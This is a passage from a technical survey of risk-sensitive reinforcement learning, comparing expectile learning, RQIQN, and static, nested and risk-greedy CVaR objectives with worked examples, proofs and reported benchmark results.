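An older approach builds the attitude into the learning rule. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a rule that it credits to Mihatsch and Neuneier (2002). The agent keeps a single value V for each option and updates it after every outcome:

V ← V + η(outcome − V)

The learning rate η is η₊ if the outcome is at least V and η₋ if it is lower. With equal rates and small steps, V settles near the mean. If η₋ is three times η₊, V settles where the average excess is three times the average shortfall. For B this happens at 4.67, where the average shortfall is 0.25 × 2.67 = 0.67 and the average excess is 0.5 × 1.33 + 0.25 × 5.33 = 2. *Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles* (2025) proves that this kind of learning converges to a statistic called an expectile.

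The table adds action C, which returns −4, 4 or 16 with B's probabilities.

| η₋ : η₊ | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 : 1 | 5 | 4.67 | 2 | A |
| 1 : 1 | 5 | 6 | 5 | B |
| 1 : 3 | 5 | 7.33 | 8.67 | C |

The choices match those of an agent that averages the worst quarter of returns, all of them, or the best quarter. In the long run, V depends only on the randomness of the outcomes, so the risk attitude is toward aleatoric uncertainty. *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives a smoother rule, under which the value of normally distributed outcomes is their mean plus β/2 times their variance, so a negative β makes the agent cautious.

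Unlike an agent with a quantile critic, this agent stores only one number for each option. It cannot recover B's mean of 6 from the stored value of 4.67, so it has to relearn its values if its risk attitude changes. Applying the rule at every step also compounds its effect. If the agent learns three times as fast from negative errors as from positive ones, it values a fair coin flip that returns 0 or 1 at 0.25, and a hundred flips at 25. Applying the same expectile once to the total would give about 48.

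The value 4.67 is wrong as a forecast of B's average payment, but it may be what the designer wants as a cautious score. Researchers who fit this model to behaviour interpret it both ways. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* treats a larger η₋ as greater sensitivity to losses. *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* (2024) calls the same pattern pessimistic updating of beliefs, and finds the optimistic pattern in both a language model and human participants.

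*Depression as a disorder of distributional coding* (2025) discusses a proposal that depression lowers the learning rate for positive outcomes and either raises the rate for negative ones or leaves it unchanged. In *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Shen, Tobia and colleagues (2013) fitted a related model with utility functions to people's choices. The model fit these choices significantly better than a risk-neutral model did, and the researchers used prospect theory to interpret the result as a matter of preferences.

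Choices alone cannot settle which reading is right, but asking people to forecast B's average payment as well would help.

### Widening the estimate without moving its mean

RQIQN, a 2026 method by Zhang and colleagues, restores lost spread by correcting the targets without changing their mean. A neutral score therefore stays the same, while cautious and bold scores move apart. Zhang and colleagues derive the correction from the worst case over small changes to the estimated target distribution, so it guards against estimation errors, and any effect on a cautious agent's choices is indirect.

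That effect can still change the agent's choice. Suppose a short route gives a guaranteed return of 5 after one step and a long route gives a guaranteed 6 after four steps, without discounting. With the simple correction ε(2τ − 1) and ε fixed at 1, each step lowers the learned CVaR at level 0.25 by 0.75, so the short route scores 4.25 and the long one 3. A cautious agent takes the short route although neither carries any risk, while a neutral agent correctly takes the long one. The problem disappears as ε falls towards zero.

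The default version uses a different formula, printed with the opposite sign. The text describes it as a correction to subtract, but the algorithm listing adds it. A programmer who used the printed formula in the printed listing would narrow the distributions instead of widening them.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method in simulated marine navigation with ten obstacles and eight vortices, using five training runs and 500 test episodes for each. The adaptive agents use a smaller α when an obstacle is near.

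| Agent | Reached goal | Collided | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit quantile network, neutral | 64.8% | 21.9% | 13.3% |
| Implicit quantile network, adaptive CVaR | 71.0% | 15.4% | 13.5% |
| RQIQN, neutral | 83.2% | 16.5% | 0.3% |
| RQIQN, adaptive CVaR | 85.6% | 14.2% | 0.2% |

The two neutral agents have the same risk attitude, so the gain of 18 points must come from learning. Part of it may reflect a single bad run. The neutral implicit quantile network's timeout rate has a standard deviation of 29.5 points across its five runs, about what would result if one run timed out in two thirds of its episodes and the other four almost never did. Switching RQIQN from neutral to adaptive scoring changes only the risk attitude. With that switch, collisions fell by about two points and the duration of successful trips rose from 37.6 to 39.2 seconds.

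In tests on nine Atari games, RQIQN averaged over all fractions and beat the implicit quantile network on most games, but not on *NameThisGame*. On *Qbert*, versions with the simple correction did worse than the default.

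## Why risk-greedy choices can fail over a whole episode

An agent can predict every return distribution correctly, choose the action whose future returns have the best CVaR in every state, and still get a poor CVaR over the whole episode. This problem doesn't arise when maximising the mean, because a plan with the best mean from the start also has the best mean from every later state it can reach. With CVaR, the best choice in a later state can be a bad choice when judged from the start, so the designer has to decide from which point the agent should measure its risk.

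### Three ways to apply CVaR over several steps

Static CVaR applies the risk measure once, to the return of the whole episode seen from its start. The agent looks for the policy with the highest

CVaR(R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …)

At α = 0.1, this is the average return over the worst tenth of episodes.

Nested CVaR applies the measure again at every step. The score of action a in state x is

D(x, a) = CVaR(R + γD(X′, a\*)), where a\* maximises D(X′, a′) over a′

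The next state's score is already a CVaR, so the score at the start is a CVaR of CVaRs, nested once for each step of the episode.

Risk-greedy selection also uses the same α in every state, but its update passes back a whole return distribution instead of a single score:

Z(x, a) ← R + γZ(X′, a\*), where a\* maximises CVaR(Z(X′, a′)) over a′

The risk-greedy rule is a way of choosing actions that neither objective implies. In *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, Gagne and Dayan (2021) compare it with both objectives, calling the rule "fixed" and static CVaR "precommitted". All three coincide at α = 1, as α approaches 0, and whenever the episode has only one step.

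### A safe choice that lowers the episode's CVaR

Lim and Malik (2022), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies*, prove by counterexample that risk-greedy selection does not in general find the optimal policy for either objective. In their main example, the first state gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7, and the episode ends. Otherwise it gives 0 and leads to a second state, where the agent chooses between a certain 0.05 and a gamble that pays 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 with probability 0.3. There is no discounting, and α is 0.2. (They leave the probabilities general, and these numbers are one case.)

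In the second state, the gamble's zeros fill the whole worst fifth of its distribution, so its CVaR is 0 and the risk-greedy agent takes the certain 0.05. The episode then returns 0.05 with probability 0.3 and 1 otherwise, which gives a CVaR of 0.05. If the agent gambled instead, the episode would return 0 only when both steps went badly, with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The worst fifth of episodes would contain all of those zeros and some ones:

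(0.09 × 0 + 0.11 × 1)/0.2 = 0.55

| Choice in the second state | CVaR seen from the second state | CVaR of the whole episode | Nested CVaR at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Gamble | 0 | 0.55 | 0 |

The agent mistakenly judges the gamble by the worst 20% of its outcomes. Only 30% of episodes reach the second state, and the worst 20% of all episodes are among them. For the episode as a whole, the agent should therefore consider the worst two thirds (0.2/0.3) of the gamble's outcomes, and the gamble's CVaR at that level is 0.55.

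The agent reaches the second state only after a reward of 0, so a policy that depends only on the current state can gamble there and be optimal for static CVaR. The risk-greedy rule does not find this policy, even though the policy requires no memory.

The loss from risk-greedy choices can be much larger. Zhou and colleagues give an example with two decisions in a row, again without discounting, and α = 0.1. Each time, the agent can accept a certain −5 or a gamble that pays 100 with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1. At the second decision, the gamble's CVaR is −10, so the risk-greedy agent takes −5. Given that later choice, gambling at the first decision would lead to a total of 95 or −15, with a CVaR of −15, while taking −5 leads to a certain −10. The agent therefore takes −5 both times, although two independent gambles would have a CVaR of 79.

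Gambling both times returns 200 with probability 0.81, 90 with probability 0.18 and −20 with probability 0.01. The worst tenth contains all of the −20s and is otherwise made up of 90s:

(0.01 × (−20) + 0.09 × 90)/0.1 = 79

The paper's table gives 7.9 because it omits the division by 0.1, although the appendix gives 79 for the same distribution. Adding more decisions of this kind widens the gap. With ten of them, the risk-greedy agent accepts a certain −50, while gambling every time has a CVaR of about 687. Several losses in ten gambles are unlikely, but the agent does not take this into account because it evaluates each gamble as if it will choose the certain option in every later decision.

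### The same gamble, accepted or refused

Risk-greedy selection does not generally optimise nested CVaR, although both lead to the certain 0.05 in the main example. Lim and Malik show this with a companion example in which the agent chooses only once, at the start, between a certain 0.05 and a two-stage lottery. With probability 0.7, the lottery leads to a state that gives a reward of 1. Otherwise, it leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 with probability 0.3.

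The lottery returns 0 with probability 0.09, so its CVaR at level 0.2 is 0.55 and the risk-greedy agent enters it. Under nested CVaR, the less favourable state has a value of 0. The lottery then becomes a 0.3 chance of 0 and a 0.7 chance of 1, which also has a CVaR of 0. The certain 0.05 is therefore optimal under nested CVaR.

In both examples, the agent can obtain a return of 1 with probability 0.91 and 0 with probability 0.09. The risk-greedy agent accepts this distribution when it chooses before the first random step but gives it up when it chooses afterwards.

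This is an example of time inconsistency. Shapiro and Li (2026), in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, call a policy time consistent if it is optimal at the start and remains optimal at every later stage, given what has happened so far. Policies optimal for static CVaR often fail this test when each later stage is scored by CVaR at the same α. Shapiro and Li point out that whether a policy is time consistent depends on how one scores the later stages. In the main example, gambling becomes time consistent if the second state uses a level of two thirds.

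There is little room to avoid the conflict by choosing a better-behaved measure of the same type. Shapiro and Li cite a result that, among coherent risk measures that depend only on the distribution of outcomes, only the mean and the worst case equal a nesting of conditional measures of the same kind. This excludes CVaR at any α strictly between 0 and 1.

### When the best action depends on past reward

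In Lim and Malik's main example, the second state always follows a reward of 0. If an agent can instead reach the same state with different amounts of reward, the best action there may depend on the amount. In that case, no rule based only on the state can be optimal.

Suppose the first step pays 0 or 4 with equal probability and always leads to the same state. There, the agent chooses between the earlier action A, which returns 5, and action B, which returns 2, 6 or 10 with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. With α = 0.75 and no discounting, the four possible plans have these scores:

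| Action after a reward of 0 | Action after a reward of 4 | CVaR of the whole episode |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | 6.33 |
| A | B | 6.00 |
| B | A | 6.83 |
| B | B | 6.67 |

The best plan takes B after 0 and A after 4. After 0, most of the remaining possible outcomes fall in the worst three quarters of episodes, so the agent benefits from B's higher mean. After 4, A guarantees a total of 9, which B would put at risk. The risk-greedy agent ignores the first reward and compares A's 5 with B's CVaR of 4.67, so it always takes A and gets 6.33.

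Here the agent should gamble after bad luck. Lim and Malik describe the opposite pattern, in which an agent can take more risk once it has collected a lot. This would happen if the first step paid 0 or 20 and α were 0.5, because every episode with a first reward of 20 would lie outside the worst half whatever the agent did next. After receiving 20, the agent could take B for its higher mean without lowering the episode's CVaR. A rule such as "be more cautious after losses" would therefore not work in general. The agent must compare its total so far with the returns that make up the tail, and methods that optimise static CVaR do this with a running threshold.

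Gagne and Dayan built a small gridworld in which all three approaches lead to different behaviour. The agent starts in the top left corner, above a lava pit. Leaving the grid on the right earns 3, leaving on the left costs 2, and falling off the bottom costs 15. Any move can make the agent slip down a row, and moves to the right are twice as likely to do so as moves to the left. At α = 0.18, the three optimal policies are:

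| Approach | Top row | After slipping to a lower row |
|---|---|---|
| Static CVaR | heads for the goal | still heads for the goal |
| Risk-greedy | heads for the goal | turns back and quits |
| Nested CVaR | quits at once | quits |

The static policy heads for the goal even from the bottom row, next to the lava. An agent that started its episode there, with the same α, would turn back. But for an agent that started at the top, episodes with a slip to the bottom row are already among the worst 18%, and giving up after the slip would lower their average return. The risk-greedy agent accepts the risk of setting out, then abandons the goal after a slip. Moghimi and Ku note that its choices in different states are not necessarily aligned.

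### Why the updates lose their guarantee

The convergence guarantee for the mean, described earlier, relies on being able to compute an action's mean return in each update from only the mean returns of the next states.

CVaR lacks this property, since actions with the same CVaR can have very different distributions. Zhou and colleagues show the consequence by changing the certain payment at the second decision of their example from −5 to −10, which gives it the same CVaR at level 0.1 as the gamble. Suppose the agent gambles at the first decision. If the update breaks the tie in favour of the second gamble, the CVaR at the first decision is 79. If it breaks the tie in favour of the certain payment, the total is 90 or −20 and the CVaR is −20. Two critics with identical distributions can therefore be 99 apart after one update, whereas a contraction would keep their distance at zero.

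Exact ties are rare with learned distributions, but near ties cause the same problem. If the certain payment is −9.99, an agent with an accurate critic takes it, and the CVaR at the first decision is −19.99. If the critic underestimates the payment by 0.02, the agent picks the gamble instead, and the CVaR at the first decision is 79. A small error in one state therefore changes the CVaR of an earlier state by about 99, in this case for the better.

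Policy improvement is also unreliable with CVaR, because switching to a better action in one state can make an earlier state worse. This never happens with the mean. In Lim and Malik's main example, switching from the gamble to the certain 0.05 raises the second state's CVaR from 0 to 0.05 but lowers the first state's from 0.55 to 0.05.

Risk-greedy training does not have to oscillate. Zhou and colleagues write that the updates do not converge, but their argument for endless switching depends on the agent breaking ties at random. If episodes have a fixed maximum length and the agent always breaks ties the same way, exact updates settle the choices at the last step first, then those at the step before, and so on. In Lim and Malik's examples, the updates converge but can reach the wrong policy.

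### What working backwards can optimise

Dynamic programming solves the last step first and then works backward. Marthe and colleagues ask which scores an agent can optimise exactly in this way. They assume episodes of fixed length, no discounting, known probabilities and a critic that stores every return distribution without error. In each state, the agent keeps the action with the best score and passes that action's full return distribution back to the previous step.

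They prove that a score must have two properties for this to work in every such problem:

- **Independence.** As in expected utility theory, mixing two distributions with the same third one must not reverse their order.
- **Translation.** Adding the same amount to every return must not reverse the order either.

Independence is necessary because an agent may reach a state only some of the time, and its choice there must be right whatever happens the rest of the time. CVaR fails this condition, as the earlier coin-toss example showed for the range [0, 0.5]. It also fails in Lim and Malik's main example, where the certain 0.05 beats the gamble when the two are compared directly, but loses once both are mixed with a 0.7 chance of getting 1.

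Adding the same constant to every return must not change how actions are ranked, because the agent may already have collected some reward. CVaR satisfies this condition, but square-root utility does not, because it makes the agent more willing to gamble as its total reward rises.

The theorem of Marthe and colleagues states that, among scores that change continuously with the distribution (in the W₁ distance), only the exponential utilities can be optimised exactly:

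(1/λ) log E[exp(λZ)]

A negative λ makes the agent cautious, and a positive λ makes it risk-seeking. As λ approaches 0, the score approaches the mean. Any score that ranks distributions in the same order as one of these counts as equivalent to it.

The proof has two parts. A classical theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern implies that a continuous score with the independence property ranks distributions by the expected value of some utility function f. Now take a coin flip between 0 and h, and let φ(h) be the certain payment that is equally good. By the translation property, the two must remain equally good when one adds any amount x to both:

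½f(x) + ½f(x + h) = f(x + φ(h))

Differentiating twice with respect to h and setting h to 0 gives f″(x) = 4φ″(0)f′(x), where φ″(0) is a constant. The only solutions are straight lines and exponentials.

In Lim and Malik's main example, an agent with λ = −3 gambles in the second state because it values the gamble at 0.36, more than the certain 0.05 it could take instead. At the start of the episode, the plan to gamble scores 0.67 and the plan to take the certain 0.05 scores 0.41, so the agent makes the same choice there.

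CVaR is continuous in the required sense, so the theorem excludes it at every α below 1. The theorem does not cover a single quantile, because it is not continuous, but a quantile fails the independence condition directly. Learning whole distributions does not fix either failure, and classical methods could already optimise the remaining scores with a single number for each action. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* similarly describes earlier distributional methods as limited to the expected utilities that classic dynamic programming can handle.

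The theorem's guarantee for exponential utilities assumes no discounting. With discounting, a reward h steps away is multiplied by γʰ, so an exponential utility keeps this guarantee only if λ shrinks by the same factor, and the policy then depends on the time step. The theorem also applies to the state as the designer defined it, so adding the reward collected so far to the state makes static CVaR tractable without contradicting the theorem.

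### The case for risk-greedy selection

The main attraction of the rule is that it works with an ordinary quantile critic and does not require the agent to store past rewards.

The risk-greedy rule is also self-consistent, in that the agent takes the action with the best CVaR from each state on, given how it will actually behave later. Gagne and Dayan describe a risk-greedy agent that would prefer one plan at the start and abandon it later, but if the critic's updates use the same rule, its predictions already account for that change. In Lim and Malik's main example, such a critic correctly predicts a final return of 0.05 or 1.

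Risk-greedy selection, which ignores past rewards, may be what a user wants when the start of the episode has no special importance. A delivery robot's episode could be a single trip or a whole day, and static CVaR can lead to different actions in the same situation depending on which the designer chooses. A person who takes over the robot halfway through the day might prefer risk-greedy selection to a policy that takes risks now to improve an average measured from that morning.

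If the agent makes only one decision, such as choosing a medical dose once, and the critic is accurate, the rule gives exactly the static optimum. This holds even when random steps follow the decision, because the agent compares complete return distributions. That is why the rule finds the static optimum in Lim and Malik's companion example and nested CVaR does not.

The loss from risk-greedy choices may be small even over several decisions. Lim and Malik test a chain of three decisions with γ = 0.9 and two actions whose rewards are normally distributed. One action's reward has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the other's has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4. At α = 0.7, the risk-greedy agent always takes the steadier action, for an episode CVaR of 1.86. Always taking the riskier one would give 1.93, because independent variations partly cancel over three steps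 and make that action less dangerous over the episode than in any single step. But the difference is only about 4%, far smaller than the gap between −10 and 79. Large losses seem to require gambles with rare bad outcomes and much better ordinary ones.

Short tasks may not reveal any difference between the risk-greedy, static and nested versions of CVaR. Gagne and Dayan fitted all three to the choices of 792 people in a task with two decisions per trial and got equivalent results.

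### The case for nested risk

An agent can optimise nested CVaR with ordinary methods. In *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures*, Bäuerle and Glauner (2020) prove that, under certain continuity conditions, some optimal policy depends only on the current state and the time step, and that one can compute it by working backwards from the final step. If the risk measure is coherent, as CVaR is, and the problem is discounted with no fixed end, the updates are a contraction and the optimal policy does not depend on the time step either. The agent has no reason to abandon its plan, because in every later state it uses the same scores it used to make the plan.

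Bäuerle and Glauner also interpret the objective over the whole episode by linking it to distributionally robust decision-making. CVaR at level α is the lowest mean an adversary could produce by changing the probabilities of outcomes, if it can multiply each by at most 1/α. Under static CVaR, the adversary may do this once, to the probabilities of complete episodes, while under nested CVaR it may do so at every step.

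In the companion example, α = 0.2 lets an adversary multiply probabilities by up to 5. The static adversary raises the probability of a zero return from 0.09 to 0.45, which leaves a mean of 0.55. The nested adversary raises the chance of a bad step from 0.3 to 1 at each step, which reduces the mean to 0. This much caution makes sense if the agent's model could be wrong at every step, but less so if the probabilities are well known and the only worry is bad luck.

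The repeated allowance can let a very unlikely loss determine the agent's choice. In an example by Gagne and Dayan with α = 0.1, the agent can accept a certain loss of 4 or take a path that pays 2 with probability 0.9. The path can also lead to a loss of 5, but only if four events with probability 0.1 each occur in succession, which has a one in ten thousand chance. The nested adversary multiplies each probability by 10 and makes the loss of 5 certain, so the agent accepts the loss of 4. If the agent took the path and made the safe choice along the way, its static CVaR would be −0.005.

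Nested CVaR can also be too optimistic, as Lim and Malik note. Suppose, again with α = 0.2, that an episode leads with probability 0.1 to a state that returns 0. Otherwise, it leads to a second state that returns 0 with probability 0.1 and 1 with probability 0.9. Then 19% of episodes return 0, so the static CVaR is 0.01/0.2 = 0.05. The nested calculation gives the second state a value of 0.5 and the whole episode a value of 0.25. An agent that used it would choose this episode over a guaranteed return of 0.2.

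These distortions make nested CVaR hard to interpret, because a level of 0.1 no longer refers to the worst tenth of anything a user could observe over complete episodes. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* and therefore choose static CVaR, although it has no Bellman equation on the original state alone. Nested CVaR also depends on how the designer divides time into steps. If the companion example's two-stage lottery took place in a single step, with the same 0.09 chance of returning 0, its nested CVaR would rise from 0 to 0.55 and the agent would enter it.

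## Tracking past reward to control the risk of the whole episode

To optimise static CVaR, an agent has to compare the reward it has collected with the returns that make up the worst share α of episodes. A formula that Rockafellar and Uryasev published in 2000 reduces this comparison to a single number, a threshold s:

CVaR(Z) = max over s of { s − (1/α) × E[(s − Z)₊] }

The term (s − Z)₊ is the shortfall, meaning the amount by which the return Z falls below s, or zero if it doesn't. (The average shortfall in this formula is not the "expected shortfall" that some authors use as a name for CVaR.)

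Action B returns 2, 6 or 10 with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. With α = 0.5 and a threshold s of 6, the average shortfall is 0.25 × 4 = 1 and the formula gives 6 − 1/0.5 = 4. Thresholds of 2 and 10 both give 2. The maximum, 4, is B's CVaR. The best threshold is always the α-quantile of the return, because raising s increases the formula's value only while the probability of a return below s is less than α.

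For a fixed threshold s, only the average shortfall depends on the policy, and an agent can minimise an average by working backwards from the end of the episode. The problem therefore splits into an inner search for the policy with the lowest average shortfall at each s and an outer search for the best s.

### Carrying the threshold through an episode

Lim and Malik build on a method by Bäuerle and Ott (2011), who add the threshold to the state and update it after every reward r:

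s ← (s − r)/γ

Subtracting the reward removes what the agent has just collected, and dividing by γ converts the remainder to a return counted from the next step. With γ = 0.9, a threshold of 10 and a reward of 1, the new threshold is (10 − 1)/0.9 = 10, so the agent still needs a return of 10 from the next state. This threshold is all the agent has to remember about the past.

In Lim and Malik's main example, where the risk-greedy agent wrongly took a guaranteed reward of 0.05, the right starting threshold is 1. The agent reaches the second state after a reward of 0, so the threshold there is still 1. The guaranteed reward has a shortfall of 0.95. The gamble, which gives 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, has an average shortfall of 0.3, so the agent correctly gambles.

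The threshold also lets the agent choose different actions in the same state, depending on the reward it has already received. In the earlier example with α = 0.75, the agent received a first reward of 0 or 4, then chose between B and action A, which always returns 5. The best starting threshold is 9. After a reward of 0, the agent still needs 9, and B has the lower average shortfall (3.25, compared with 4 for A). After a reward of 4, it needs only 5, which A guarantees. Choosing B after 0 and A after 4 gives the best CVaR, 6.83.

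All of this depends on the starting threshold. The table shows the outer search in Lim and Malik's example, with α = 0.2.

| Starting threshold | Best choice in the second state | Average shortfall of the episode | Value of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | certain 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.07 | certain 0.05 | 0.006 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | gamble | 0.045 | 0.275 |
| 1 | gamble | 0.09 | 0.55 |
| 1.2 | gamble | 0.29 | −0.25 |

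The value has one peak at a threshold of 0.05 and a much higher one at a threshold of 1. An agent that alternates between finding the best policy for a threshold and resetting the threshold to the α-quantile of that policy's return can therefore get stuck at the lower peak. If it starts with the certain 0.05, it sets the threshold to 0.05, where the certain 0.05 is the best choice, so it never discovers the gamble. Searching the whole range of thresholds avoids this problem.

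### Lim and Malik's algorithm

A critic that treats the threshold as part of the state has much more to learn, and Lim and Malik worried that an agent would have to experience each transition under many thresholds. Their algorithm keeps the ordinary critic, with one return distribution for each state and action, and uses the threshold only to choose actions. In each episode, the agent follows these steps:

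1. In the first state, it takes the action whose return distribution has the highest CVaR.
2. It sets s to the α-quantile of that distribution.
3. After each reward, it updates s to (s − r)/γ.
4. In each later state, it takes the action with the lowest average shortfall below s.

With N quantiles, the average shortfall is the mean of (s − θᵢ)₊ over the critic's outputs θᵢ. Training is the same as for QR-DQN, except that the agent stores the threshold s with each transition and the update uses the next action with the lowest average shortfall below (s − r)/γ.

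Lim and Malik prove that an agent using this method follows the optimal policy for static CVaR if that policy is unique and depends only on the current state, and the critic already holds its return distributions. The update also leaves those distributions unchanged if the same policy remains optimal at the thresholds that other actions would lead to. Lim and Malik do not prove that training reaches this fixed point from a different start, although it did on simple problems, including some where the best policy depended on past reward.

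One distribution per state and action is generally not enough. Suppose the example with a first reward of 0 or 4 had an extra state, with a single action and no reward, just before the choice between A and B. The return from the extra state should be B's after a reward of 0 and A's after a reward of 4, but the critic can only learn a mixture of the two. It would then predict a CVaR of 6.33 for the episode instead of the correct 6.83. If the agent were offered a guaranteed return of 6.5 at the start, it would wrongly accept.

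### What the algorithm achieved

Lim and Malik report that in their four-state chain of three decisions, described earlier, always taking the riskier action is the best fixed plan above an α of about 0.625, and always taking the steadier one is best below it. For the last decision alone, the switch comes at about 0.83, so a risk-greedy agent is too cautious between the two levels. (A direct calculation from the normal distributions gives switch points of 0.65 and 0.81.) The new agent had a higher CVaR than the risk-greedy one at every level tested. Outside the range between the switch points, both agents should prefer the same fixed plan, so any real gain there must come from responding to past rewards.

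The second test was option trading. The agent holds the right to sell a share at a fixed price and decides on each of up to 100 days whether to use it. Lim and Malik fitted a price simulator to ten large American stocks from 2005 to 2015, trained the agents on it, and tested them on simulated prices and on real prices from 2016 to 2019. The new agent did better than the risk-greedy and risk-neutral ones on both, especially at low α. The evidence from real prices is more limited because each policy was tested on only ten episodes per stock, so each CVaR estimate at α = 0.2 uses only the two worst episodes.

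Lim and Malik also trained an implicit quantile network on the Atari game *Asterix* for CVaR at level 0.25, with three random seeds and 30 million steps each. The new agent's returns were more concentrated, and its CVaR was better overall than that of the risk-neutral and risk-greedy agents. The risk-greedy agent had a worse mean and a worse CVaR than the risk-neutral one, although it was supposed to improve CVaR. These returns were discounted at γ = 0.99, so a reward 500 steps into the game counted for less than 1% of its value, and the comparison mostly reflects play early in the game. Lim and Malik add that longer training might change the outcome.

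One practical problem remained open. The agent learns from stored transitions, and the stored thresholds become outdated as its policy changes.

### A return distribution for every threshold

*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires et al., 2025) gives the critic the threshold as an input, so the critic can learn a separate return distribution for each threshold. The paper tracks the "stock" c, which is the threshold with its sign reversed, so the update becomes c ← (c + r)/γ.

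Tracking past reward lets an agent optimise more kinds of score by working backwards. Marthe and colleagues had shown that an agent that ignores past reward can optimise only exponential utilities this way, partly because adding the same amount to every return must not change its choice. The stock already includes past reward, so that condition no longer applies. In undiscounted episodes of limited length, the agent can optimise any expected utility. With discounting and no fixed end, the proof also requires that multiplying all returns by γ leaves their ranking unchanged and that utility changes at a limited rate. The average shortfall meets both conditions. CVaR itself still fails the independence condition, so the outer search is still needed.

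Ávila Pires and colleagues run that search over a grid of starting thresholds. They state that the loss in CVaR is at most 4ε if the grid spacing and the policy's error in average shortfall are both at most ε. This bound seems to lack a factor of 1/α. Suppose the best policy always returns 0, and another returns −10ε in one episode out of ten and 0 in the rest. The second policy's average shortfall is never more than ε worse, but its CVaR at α = 0.1 is 10ε worse.

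They also give a version for risk-seeking agents, based on a matching formula:

upper-tail average = min over s of { s + (1/α) × E[(Z − s)₊] }

The agent now maximises its average excess above each threshold, and the outer search picks the threshold with the lowest value. The paper suggests this objective for problems such as the search for new algorithms, where one exceptional solution is valuable and poor ones can be discarded.

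Ties matter more here than they do for CVaR, because randomising between actions can raise the upper-tail average above that of either action, but can never do this for CVaR. Suppose α = 0.5 and the agent chooses between a certain 5 and a gamble that pays 20 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. Their upper-tail averages are 5 and 4, but tossing a fair coin to choose between them gives 6.5, because the best half of the mixture contains only 20s and 5s. The formula gives 6.67 at a threshold of 3.33, where the two actions tie. An agent achieves this value only if it mixes them in the right proportion, and one that always breaks the tie the same way gets 5 or 4.

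Ávila Pires and colleagues' agent, DηN, is QR-DQN with the stock as an extra input. In small gridworlds, they trained it 30 times from random starting stocks and then ran each trained agent at several values of α for 200 episodes. In the cautious test, the agent went to a safe goal worth 1 when α was small. As α rose, it went more often to a goal worth 3, although the route there could carry a penalty of 2. In some episodes it collected nothing, which is a poor result at any α. They attribute this to errors in the starting threshold. If the agent estimates that every action will clear the threshold, all actions score zero and it moves at random.

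In the risk-seeking test, each of three steps down gave a reward of 1.5 with probability 1/2, while safer routes gave 1 per step. For α up to 0.1, the agent got the highest possible return, about 4.5, in roughly one episode in eight, which is the best possible rate. It ended with nothing in about 3% of episodes, compared with 12.5% for always going down. This apparent caution came from ties between actions, because after one missed reward the agent could no longer exceed its threshold, so it moved at random and often reached a sure reward. Near α = 1, its mean return was about 2.6, against a possible 2.99.

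### Several thresholds at once

A spectral risk measure is a weighted mixture of CVaR levels, and each level has its own threshold. Moghimi and Ku therefore replace the single shortfall with a weighted sum of shortfalls. The agent can track just the discounted reward so far, S, and the current discount factor, C, instead of every threshold separately, because a threshold that starts at q has the running value (q − S)/C.

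Their algorithm fixes the thresholds and trains a policy with a quantile critic, then takes the quantiles of the episode's return from the critic as the new thresholds and repeats. They prove that, with exact optimisation, the objective never falls from one round to the next, but not that the algorithm reaches the best policy. In Lim and Malik's example, it would get stuck if it started with the certain 0.05. Moghimi and Ku thought searching over all combinations of thresholds would take too much computation.

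In a simulated trading task, agents trained for CVaR at level 0.5 scored 0.27 with their method and 0.14 with risk-greedy selection. At level 0.2, risk-greedy selection scored higher, at −0.17 compared with −0.21 for their method. The table shows results from a harder task, landing a spacecraft in wind.

| Agent | Mean return | CVaR at level 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN, risk-neutral | 32.7 | −24.8 |
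| Moghimi and Ku, trained for the mean | 27.4 | −8.1 |
| Moghimi and Ku, trained for CVaR at 0.2 | 22.3 | −13.5 |
| Risk-greedy, trained for CVaR at 0.2 | 18.5 | −18.8 |
| Moghimi and Ku, half mean and half CVaR at 0.2 | 31.7 | −2.9 |

With Moghimi and Ku's method, training for CVaR gave a worse CVaR than training for the mean. They think this is partly because CVaR doesn't use the information in good episodes, and the success of the half-and-half mixture supports this explanation. But the CVaR figures have standard deviations of about 15 to 32 across seeds, so the ranking could easily change with more runs.

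### A reward at every step

The original method of Bäuerle and Ott gives the agent no reward until the end of the episode, when it learns its shortfall. This sparse signal makes it hard to tell which actions helped. Muni and colleagues identify a second problem, which appears when episodes have no fixed end. Each update sets the value of a state and threshold to γ times the value of the next pair, with no reward added. A table of values that starts at zero therefore stays at zero, and any other bounded starting values shrink towards zero. The correct values do not shrink this way, but only because they are unbounded, since the shortfall grows without limit as the threshold rises.

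Their remedy is to measure shortfall relative to what it would be if no more reward arrived. Written in terms of the threshold s, the agent receives the following reward at each step:

s₊ − (s − r)₊

This is the amount by which r reduces the remaining shortfall. At a threshold of 5, a reward of 2 counts as 2, while a reward of 8 counts as only 5 because the shortfall is then zero. The discounted sum of these rewards over the episode is the starting threshold (if positive) minus the final shortfall, so the best policy at each threshold is unchanged.

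The new values are bounded, and Muni and colleagues prove that the update is a contraction from any bounded starting point. They also show that the agent can ignore thresholds beyond ±r_max/(1 − γ), where r_max is the largest possible reward magnitude. This bound sets the range of the outer search, which Ávila Pires and colleagues had left to be chosen case by case.

The threshold is still a continuous variable, so storing it on a grid can introduce error. If all rewards have the same sign and the grid spacing is Δ, the error in CVaR is at most γΔ/((1 − γ)α). For example, if γ = 0.9, α = 0.1 and rewards lie between −1 and 0, a spacing of 0.01 requires 2,001 thresholds for every state. The error bound is still 0.9, for returns between −10 and 0.

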